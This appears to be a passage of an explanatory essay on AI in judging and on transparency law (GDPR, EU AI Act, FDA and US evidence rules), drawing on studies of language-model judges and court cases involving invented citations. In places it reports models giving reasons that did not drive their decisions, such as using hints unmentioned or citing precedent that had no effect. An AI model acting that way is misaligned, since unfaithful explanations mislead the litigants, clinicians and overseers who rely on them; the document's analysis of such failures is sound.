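Reasons help the losing party decide whether to appeal. Someone who learns only that they must pay $10,000 cannot tell whether the judge misread a statute or disbelieved a witness. An appeal court will readily correct a misread statute but seldom second-guesses a judge who watched the witness testify.

In common-law countries, reasons also bind later courts. If a court orders a defendant to pay $10,000 because a statute covers online sales, the order affects only the parties, but lower courts must follow that reading of the statute in later cases.

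Having to write reasons constrains the judge as well. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) cites an appeal court's observation that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. It also cites the Supreme Court of Canada's view that people are more likely to feel fairly treated if they receive reasons. A judge who gives reasons shows respect for the losing party, who can see that someone considered their arguments. The UK adults who imagined losing an AI-assisted case responded to explanations in much the same way.

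### Reasons that did not produce the result

A language model can write a judgment that cites the right statute, answers both sides' arguments and reaches a lawful result, even if something other than those reasons determined the result. Models have taken answers from hints without mentioning the hints. A model could similarly favour the party whose argument came first, then write a judgment that justifies the result by the wording of the contract.

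Critics have long doubted that human judges' written reasons fully explain their decisions. Formalists think judges should decide cases by applying legal rules to the facts. Realists reply that judges also respond to ideology, policy or sympathy, whether or not they mention these influences in their written reasons.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a language model with an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had already run on 31 US federal judges and, later, on law students. The participants heard an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Each participant received a precedent that favoured either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The commander's character also varied, although it was supposed to be legally irrelevant. He was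 either a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times with GPT-4o. The differences they report between groups imply that the following shares of each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent favoured | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
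| Sympathetic | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93% of the time and the sympathetic defendant's only 56% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The model followed precedent more closely than they did, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions.

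The sample was small, with six to ten judges for each version, and the judges had only an hour. Three of them wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the result they chose, which may reflect haste more than hidden motives. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that a judge could treat remorse as evidence of what the commander had intended. Still, the study is some evidence that judges' reasons can leave out what influenced their decisions.

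The model's stated reasons were not a reliable guide to its decisions either. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. Yet 89% of its explanations referred to precedent. This does not prove that the explanations were false, because a judgment can mention a precedent in order to reject it. But anyone who judged precedent's influence by how often the model cited it would have greatly overestimated that influence.

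A model is in one respect easier to investigate than a judge, because researchers can change the defendant's character and run the same case again, while a judge can't forget the first hearing. However, as with a biased diagnostic model, a fault in a legal model could affect far more people than one judge's sympathies do. Courts also have rules for familiar human weaknesses, such as requiring judges to step aside when a relative is a party, but they have much less experience with the weaknesses of models.

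### Whether valid reasons are enough

Perhaps it doesn't matter how a decision was reached if the reasons given for it are valid. Mathematicians accept a sound proof even if its author first guessed the answer, and a losing party could likewise accept a soundly reasoned judgment.

This reply is largely right about appeals and precedent. An appeal court can look for legal errors in the written reasons, and later judges apply those reasons without knowing what the author was thinking.

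It is less convincing about the constraint on the judge. Having to write reasons constrains a judge only if failing to find good ones can change the result. A judge who cannot write a convincing justification for a decision learns that it may be wrong, but a language model can write a fluent case for almost any result. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models argue both sides of the same 15 appeals as convincingly as they could.

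Those 15 appeals had also divided the judges who originally heard them, so competent lawyers had given reasons for each result. In such a case, a model could write a sound judgment for either the landlord or the tenant. If it wrote one for the landlord, the soundness of its reasons would not explain why the tenant had lost. Sentencing raises the same problem, because reasons that support four years in prison will often support five.

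Valid reasons may therefore be enough when the law requires a particular result. When the law leaves the judge a choice, the parties also need some assurance about how the judge made it, and they usually get that from the judge's independence and duty to consider both sides.

### A secret score in sentencing

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who openly gave reasons for ruling out probation for Eric Loomis. One reason was that COMPAS, a commercial program, had rated him as likely to reoffend. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis could not examine how the program had calculated his score.

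Chesterman reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other independent factors supported it and the score was "not determinative". But the court had reservations about such programs, and required future scores to come with a written warning about the secrecy of the method and the limits of its accuracy.

The court's test does not cover cases where a score affects a sentence without determining it. A judge might impose six years instead of five because of a high score and still cite other factors that justified prison. The defendant would serve an extra year for a reason that nobody in court could examine. The warning advises judges to be careful but contains no guidance on how much weight to give the score.

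A court could have dealt with the secrecy in *Loomis* by ordering the company to disclose its method to an expert. Disclosure would not have been enough if the score had come from what Chesterman calls a "naturally opaque" system, such as a large language model.

### Judgments with invented authorities

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, concerned a divorced father who wanted to move his two children to a cheaper school. An acting (temporary) judge ordered that the children stay at their private school while the father tried to appeal. His lawyers then found that the judgment misquoted cases, gave citations that led to unrelated cases, and relied repeatedly on a case that did not exist.

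On 31 July 2026, three appeal judges upheld the order. Two of them considered it correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the errors. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but made no finding that anyone had used it, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond.

Opperman wrote that judicial authority must remain "human, accountable and transparent". She would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. She also argued that law has to be verifiable, meaning that others can find and check it. She therefore reconsidered the order using real authorities, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge's conduct to the regulator of the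 legal profession.

In the end, the father received valid reasons from judges who had considered the case themselves. In a decision that Opperman quotes, India's Supreme Court took a stricter view. It held that a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law" if even a trace of invented precedent enters the process, whether or not it affected the result. That rule gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it would have overturned an order that all three South African judges thought was right.

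The Quebec court asked how much the invented authorities had mattered. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body. Its contract allowed only 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but it gave notice nearly three years after the body's final refusal. An arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. The court could not review whether he was right about the law, but it noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar notice requirement, so he could have cited a real case to support his conclusion.

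The arbitrator had instead cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. In passages that Sookman (2026) published in translation, the court found that these were the only authorities supporting his own reasoning. It concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. In April 2026 it annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

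The conclusion that he had delegated the decision is questionable. Invented citations are good evidence that he did not check his sources, but he might have decided the case himself and then used AI to find support. The court responded that reading the authorities more carefully might have changed his mind. This makes sense if writing reasons is part of deciding, and the court quoted a scholar's view that the deciding court must itself supply the justification. But it did not hold that every use of AI invalidates a decision, and it accepted that minimal use, or an error on a minor point, could lead to a different outcome.

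### The AI arbitrator and consent

Parties to an arbitration can agree to procedures that a court could not impose on them. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's award as a trainee lawyer in South Africa. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work under the arbitrator's direction. It added that an assistant must never take over the decision.

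In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that require no witnesses. Milo describes the procedure as follows:

1. The AI system reads the parties' submissions and summarises them.
2. The parties check the summary for accuracy.
3. The system drafts an award.
4. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft and finalises it.

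The parties' check could catch a mistake like the nurse's typing error, such as a wrong completion date, but not bad reasoning in the award, because the check takes place before the system drafts it. The parties depend on the human arbitrator to catch that, since the arbitrator sees the draft before issuing a decision. Experiments in medicine suggest that some reviewers will accept a wrong answer they would not have reached alone. The arbitrator's review could range from judging the case afresh to merely signing the draft, and the procedure does not reveal how thorough it was.

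The parties in Quebec had chosen a human arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to that person's judgment. If they had knowingly chosen an AI arbitrator, they could not have objected merely because AI wrote the award, but they could still have objected to invented authorities.

Arbitration also binds only the parties who consented to it, not later courts, so poor reasoning in an award does not become law for everyone else. But consent has to be informed, as Milo stresses. A homeowner who accepts a builder's standard contract may never notice an arbitration clause, and criminal defendants do not choose their court.

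### Experiments with AI judges

Suttle and Lillis tested how easily language models are swayed when they act as judges. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocates wrote arguments, and then 20 judging set-ups, some using the same models, decided who should win.

Since each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, the merits of the cases should not have favoured any of them. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

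*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂|/2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and *n* is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one won 90 of 120 cases and the other won 30, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one won every time.

All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won from 63% to more than 90% of the time.

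The ideal persuadability score is above zero, because a judge who could never be persuaded would not give the parties a real hearing. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who may be swayed just as much by good lawyers. But Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* quotes Suttle warning that a more persuadable judge gives a greater advantage to whoever can afford the best advocate.

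The effect of argument order is harder to defend. Reversing the order in which the judges read the arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for the steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Some of this was ordinary randomness, but one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced its usual answer 97% of the time when it was given only the facts, and still changed the winner in 18% of trials when the order was reversed.

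The GPT-5-nano set-up had also appeared the hardest to persuade, but the model seems mostly to have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones. When Suttle and Lillis showed it an argument for only one side, it changed its decision in most trials. A court might have mistaken its apparent resistance to persuasion for independent judgment.

The Quebec court worried that computer programs would be too rigid for decisions that require discretion. That concern fits programs that follow fixed rules, but these language models had the opposite problem. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), a separate comparison with human judgment, found that the order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's legal decisions and, less strongly, those of GPT-5.2. Better prompts did not reliably remove the effect. People are also sensitive to the order of evidence, so the finding is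 more a reason to doubt that AI removes human biases than a reason to prefer human judges.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports better results for sentencing, where every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. This is better evidence of consistency than of the greater accuracy that the study infers from it. If three judges would impose 2, 4 and 9 years, their average is 5 years and they differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A model that chose 6 years would differ from that average by only 1 year, even if the right sentence was 2 years. If the judges were all too harsh towards some group, a model that matched their average would be too.

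### How judges use AI now

Judges who discuss their use of AI mostly say it helps them with research and drafting. Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal in England used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment, and called it "jolly useful". *Judge Dread?*, from the Law Society of Ireland, reports that several countries are testing or using language models to support judges, and that IBM is working with regional courts in Germany. The UK government has announced AI legal assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales.

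Official guidance generally allows such help but forbids judges to delegate the decision. Opperman looked for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had expressly let generative AI determine the outcome, and found none. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that this never happens, because a judge who signed a draft without thinking about it would be unlikely to say so. Polling suggests that some judges and court staff already use chatbots to draft decisions.

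In South Africa and Quebec, people suspected the use of AI only because the cited cases could not be found. A better model would cite real cases accurately. Its judgments might be more reliable, but the parties would find it much harder to discover that nobody had considered their arguments. Courts that want to prevent delegation to AI therefore cannot rely for much longer on catching invented cases.

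### Authority and the threat of algocracy

The philosopher David Estlund's work on democracy suggests that a future system would not gain authority merely by reasoning about law better than any judge. Estlund argues that knowing better than others how to govern does not give someone a right to rule. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and experts may have biases that nobody has identified. A law professor may understand contracts better than the judge, but cannot order anyone to pay damages.

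In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher built on Estlund's argument to describe a "threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He worried that public bodies would come to depend on systems whose decisions people could neither understand nor take part in. The decisions might improve, but the process would lose legitimacy. Danaher considered both resisting such systems and accommodating them by keeping people involved, but doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

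A legislature could answer part of this objection by giving an AI system legal authority, as the law does for judges. Most litigants did not choose their judge either. But Danaher's concern becomes much more serious if even lawyers and appeal judges cannot understand the system. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate decisions to any computer program, however capable, so under its rule even a superhuman system could only assist.

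Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents Northon Salomão De Oliveira's argument that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. De Oliveira thinks that statistical systems cannot supply such reasons because they rely on correlations instead of the particular case. This conclusion seems hasty, since GPT-4o's explanations did discuss the particular commander's actions and the relevant precedent. The requirement that someone can defend the reasons is more persuasive, because a model cannot answer to a professional regulator, as the acting judge in South Africa may have to.

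### The case for AI adjudication

These objections have to be weighed against the delays and costs of existing courts. The Quebec dispute began in 2021, and in 2026 the parties had to start again with a new arbitrator. The South African father's separate application to reduce his maintenance payments had been pending for more than 18 months. Many people with small claims never reach a judge because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. An AI system could give them a decision within minutes at little cost, and could apply the same approach in every town.

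The argument from consistency is weaker than it appears, because a system that changes its decision when the order of the arguments changes does not treat like cases alike. Speed helps only if people can correct mistakes, and many quick rulings could move the backlog to the appeal courts. The argument from access is stronger, because a fairly accurate ruling may be a great improvement for someone who would otherwise get no decision, especially if either party can ask a human judge to hear the case afresh.

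That case is much harder to make for criminal sentencing. A defendant facing prison has not asked for a faster or cheaper service, and the state must justify the sentence even when it is short of judges.

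## Transparency duties in law and regulation

A patient or litigant may have a legal right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision, depending on where they live, what kind of system was involved and how much of the decision a person made. European Union law gives rights directly to the people affected. American federal rules mostly concern what software companies tell clinicians and what litigants must prove about a machine's output.

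### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15(1)(h) then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the organisation that controls the data must provide on request, normally within a month.

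A company could try to avoid these duties by splitting the decision between two firms. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled differently, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

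The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors sign whatever a diagnostic system recommends, but the Court considered a score that one company sold to another. A patient whose doctor read the scan and weighed the system's recommendation probably has no claim under Article 15(1)(h), even if the recommendation changed the doctor's mind.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what the information has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far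 different personal data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story written afterwards. But a credit agency can meet this standard without understanding its system. It can change one fact about the customer, run the system again, and truthfully report that the customer would have passed without last year's unpaid bill. Such a counterfactual can omit an error, as in the example of the nurse who entered the wrong heart rate. The GDPR partly makes up for this by giving people a right to see the data held about them and have mistakes corrected. Huang and Grote recommended much the same for the mortgage applicant whose bank had the wrong figures.

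The Court also limited what companies can withhold as trade secrets. A company that objects to disclosure has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer sees. National law cannot require that the trade secret always prevail. This procedure addresses secrecy, but it does not help when even experts cannot understand the model.

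### What developers owe hospitals and courts

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to this classification. The first covers AI that is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent assessment before sale. These laws include the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, as Osborne Clarke notes. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which include helping judges research or apply the law.

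*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of transparency duties under the EU AI Act. The developer prepares technical documentation, which regulators can inspect, and gives instructions to the organisation that uses the system (the deployer). For Annex III systems, the deployer also owes an explanation to the people affected.

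Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, according to the European Commission's consolidated version of the text, *Article 13*. They must also cover, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups of people and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A developer whose system has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to report.

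That argument would still have to be consistent with the article's more general requirement that the system's operation be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppose a program gives a mammogram a risk score of 9 and, according to the instructions, radiologists find cancer in 12 of every 100 mammograms with that score. A radiologist can interpret the score in the sense of knowing what it predicts, without knowing why this mammogram received it. A well-tested opaque system can comply if courts accept that meaning of "interpret", but many of the most accurate systems may not comply if courts require some account of the reasons.

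Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. This oversight aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", especially risks that persist despite the Act's other safeguards (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to override or stop it.

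A hospital could train every radiologist about over-reliance on AI, and they might still accept its wrong answers. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the supposed AI was wrong. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would have to give overseers cases with known errors and count how many they catch, because a course certificate would show only that they had been told about the problem.

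### When the high-risk duties apply

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for products under Annex I, but the EU postponed them a few days before the first date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in setting up technical standards and national authorities. The new dates for Articles 13 and 14 are as follows.

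| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses in Annex III, such as drafting judgments | 2 December 2027 |
| New products under Annex I, such as diagnostic software that needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

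Developers therefore do not have to comply with Article 13 or 14 yet. The exemption for existing systems covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a diagnostic program in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. How far the exemption extends will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

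Medical software could also end up with lighter duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection. It can limit Articles 13 and 14 in those cases, but it cannot reduce the overall level of protection. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the 2026 changes removed only machinery from the high-risk regime, so medical devices remain in it.

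### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to an explanation. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

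Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require a fully automated decision, so it can cover a judgment that a judge wrote by editing an AI draft. In its examples for *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission classifies systems as high-risk if they draft judgments, including for small claims, or select precedents by analysing the facts of a case. Transcription software falls outside the category, and a program that only polishes a judge's prose is exempt.

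The explanation of the AI's role may be the most useful part for litigants. A judgment already states the main elements of the decision, but it may not reveal that a program wrote the first draft. Courts in South Africa and Quebec discovered likely AI use only through invented citations, which better models will not produce. A duty to disclose the system's role would apply even if the system made no mistakes, but it would rely on the judge to be honest about how much the draft had influenced the result.

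Patients have a much less complete right to an explanation. Article 86 does not cover diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since such software is classed as high-risk under Annex I rather than Annex III. It does cover some other medical AI. The high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include triaging emergency patients, and the European Commission also gives the example of a system that decides whether someone is eligible for preventive screening.

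A patient could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86 if a triage program wrongly sent them to the back of the queue, but not if a program wrongly classified their mammogram as clear. This difference is hard to justify by the seriousness of the harm, because a missed cancer can be worse than a long wait. National medical law may still require the doctor to explain the diagnosis, but not necessarily the part AI played in it.

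It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The postponement of the high-risk duties covers three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual that predates the postponement, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. On a literal reading, that date still holds. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

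The exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices, and it applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers. Read literally, it could excuse a company from explaining an old system's decisions until the system's design changes significantly. A person who wants an explanation of a fully automated decision today would be safer relying on the GDPR.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC insists that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. One of the Act's recitals supports this view by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising other rights. Still, a deployer could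 accurately describe the AI's role and the main elements of a decision without giving the person anything to dispute.

### American rules on medical software

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decisions without analysing medical images or signals. It must also allow the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

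The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency expects developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in tests. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify, because clinicians may not have time to review this information. Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to regulate software merely because it offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

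When a language model reads a patient's record and suggests a diagnosis with reasons, the word "basis" could mean two things. It could mean the medical evidence for the diagnosis, which a doctor can review by checking the model's reasons against the record. The software might then qualify even if those reasons did not produce its answer. "Basis" could also mean whatever led the model to its answer, which nobody can review independently. The first meaning seems to fit the statute's aim of preventing over-reliance better, since a doctor who has checked the evidence is no longer relying primarily on the model.

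That reading gives developers an incentive to add fluent explanations to their products, since doing so could let them avoid FDA review. Xu and colleagues found that such explanations can make people more confident in wrong answers. A developer that admits its system is opaque can still sell it, but must first go through FDA review, usually by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale.

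Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record software to give the clinicians and hospitals that use it 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, such as its purpose, the patients in its training data and its results in outside tests. The rule gives patients no right to this information. Every item describes the tool in general, so a developer can complete the list without knowing why the tool flagged a particular patient.

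In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce rules for health software. Hospitals that depend on the information would be wise to require it in their contracts.

### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge may admit expert testimony only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help decide the case, rests on sufficient data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the facts. A party that submits a program's output without an expert might avoid this test. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to that output, unless it comes from a simple scientific instrument.

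The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual procedure it could not take effect before December 2027.

Suppose a party offers an AI system's estimate that a car in a video was travelling at 50 miles per hour, and shows that the system was accurate to within 2 miles per hour in 95% of 1,000 test videos, including some with similar cameras, angles and lighting. A judge might well admit the estimate, even though nobody could explain how the system reached it. The other side could test the system on more videos but could not cross-examine it.

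This resembles London's approach to medicine, in which test results replace an explanation. It works for a program that estimates a car's speed from video, because researchers can measure the true speed in test videos, but much less well for one that estimates whether a witness is lying, because researchers rarely know for certain which real witnesses lied.

Rule 707 would not have helped Eric Loomis, whose judge used a secret risk score. His case was in a state court, and the federal evidence rules do not apply at sentencing even in federal courts. The rule also would not cover a judge who privately asks a chatbot how to decide, because it concerns only the evidence that parties submit.

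### A proposal for AI agents

Most of these rules assume that a system produces one output for a person to use, but an AI agent may take many steps on its own. In a hospital, it might read a record, search a drug database, order a blood test and change a prescription. An explanation of the prescription alone would omit the agent's choice of blood test.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses this problem in a companion report on agents. One of its ten principles is legibility, defined as the ability to represent an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and affected people can understand. It distinguishes legibility from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. A complete log of 5,000 actions could make the hospital's agent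 auditable without making it legible.

Under the proposal, developers would build interfaces that explain each stage of the agent's work, and hospitals would choose which important decisions the agent flags as they happen. One suggested format includes a summary of the plan, a record of each tool's inputs and outputs, and indications of whether the agent followed its rules. None of this is legally required, and the report describes the practices as still developing.

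The tool records are probably the most valuable part, because ordinary software can produce them independently of the agent's account. If an agent writes that it checked for drug interactions, the record will show whether it queried the database and what the database returned, but not whether the agent considered the result. The companion report includes the caveat that written reasoning does not always match a model's underlying reasoning.

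### Explanation methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues examined whether existing explanation methods could satisfy the AI Act. They scored ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation includes only factors that influenced the output. They then identified which properties each article requires and combined the scores into a measure of potential compliance. The table gives some of the scores for four of the methods. Anchors produces simple rules, and DiCE produces counterfactuals.

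| Property | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only factors that mattered | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Leaves out only factors that did not matter | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Covers the full rationale | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the ten methods scored 5 for covering the full rationale, and five scored the minimum for stability. One of those five was DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, a type of explanation close to what the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. With an unstable method, two almost identical applicants might receive different but true explanations, one that a higher income would have changed the result and the other that a smaller debt would have. They could not easily compare their treatment, which matters if one of them suspects discrimination.

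The scores summarise existing research rather than new experiments. ChatGPT produced first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one. They stress that the scores are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and do not prove compliance. SHAP's top scores apply to exact calculations, and practical approximations can be less faithful. Günther and colleagues proved that even exact SHAP values may reveal nothing about how a complex system treats other people.

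Sovrano and colleagues also leave out how an organisation presents an explanation, because this varies so much with context. Yet the Court rejected complex formulas because customers could not understand them. A bank could choose the highest-scoring method and still break the law by sending a customer a chart of SHAP values. The methods also suit a credit score better than a judgment written by a language model, where thousands of words may need explaining.

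An earlier study by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors who rely on AI advice. It concluded that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet these requirements. The main weaknesses were in ensuring that explanations are correct and in indicating how confident a reader should be in them. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an explanation designed for one legal duty will satisfy another.

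### Górski's case for justification

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a person who is refused credit needs a legal justification. If so, better explanation methods might not solve the problem. Technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with a transparency rule but the customer learns nothing they can use.

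In one of Górski's examples, a loan applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. The figure may be accurate, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether the bank was allowed to consider age. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to connect it to that standard, perhaps by showing that the applicant's income would fall at retirement before they had repaid the loan. The applicant could then reply that they had a generous pension.

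Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at an idea and how they defend it, which parallels the difference between an explanation and a justification. Górski thinks the law should focus on whether a decision is defensible under legal and social norms.

This is persuasive about what helps an applicant argue back. But a bank that owed only a justification could defend a refusal by citing income when its model had instead relied on a postcode that stood in for race. The applicant could discover this only by learning what the model used. Górski's proposal is less extreme than its title, and interprets the right to an explanation as covering both a technical explanation and a legal justification. Having both is better than having either alone, because the applicant can check whether the reasons that justify the refusal also influenced it.

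Credit applicants would have to claim this broader right under the Consumer Credit Directive, not the AI Act. Górski argues that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring because the directive already gives consumers a right to a clear explanation of an automated assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision.

### Duties that an opaque system could meet

A system could meet most of these duties even if nobody understood how it reached its decisions. The table assumes that the system's developer has tested it well and describes it honestly.

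| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Could an opaque system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation to the person it decides about | Probably, with a true and intelligible counterfactual |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to deployer | Yes, if knowing what an output predicts is enough to interpret it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer to the people who oversee the system | Partly, since they can override it but may not know when they should |
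| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | Yes, if a person made the decision and can state its main elements |
| FDA exemption | Developer to clinician | Only if supporting evidence counts as the basis |
| US health-record rule | Developer to clinician | Yes |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Party offering the evidence to the court | Yes, where tests can establish reliability |

Article 86 is hardest to comply with when a person merely approves the system's output. A judge who works through a case before adopting an AI draft can state the main elements of the decision as their own reasons. But a clerk who approves every refusal by software that assesses benefit claims can report only that the software refused the claim. The software would then have to supply the explanation, and the clerk could not tell whether it was true.

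Rules of this kind can still be useful, because a hospital needs to know how often a system misses tumours in patients over 70, even if no one can explain why it missed a particular one. But a regulator should not treat compliance as evidence that someone understands the system.

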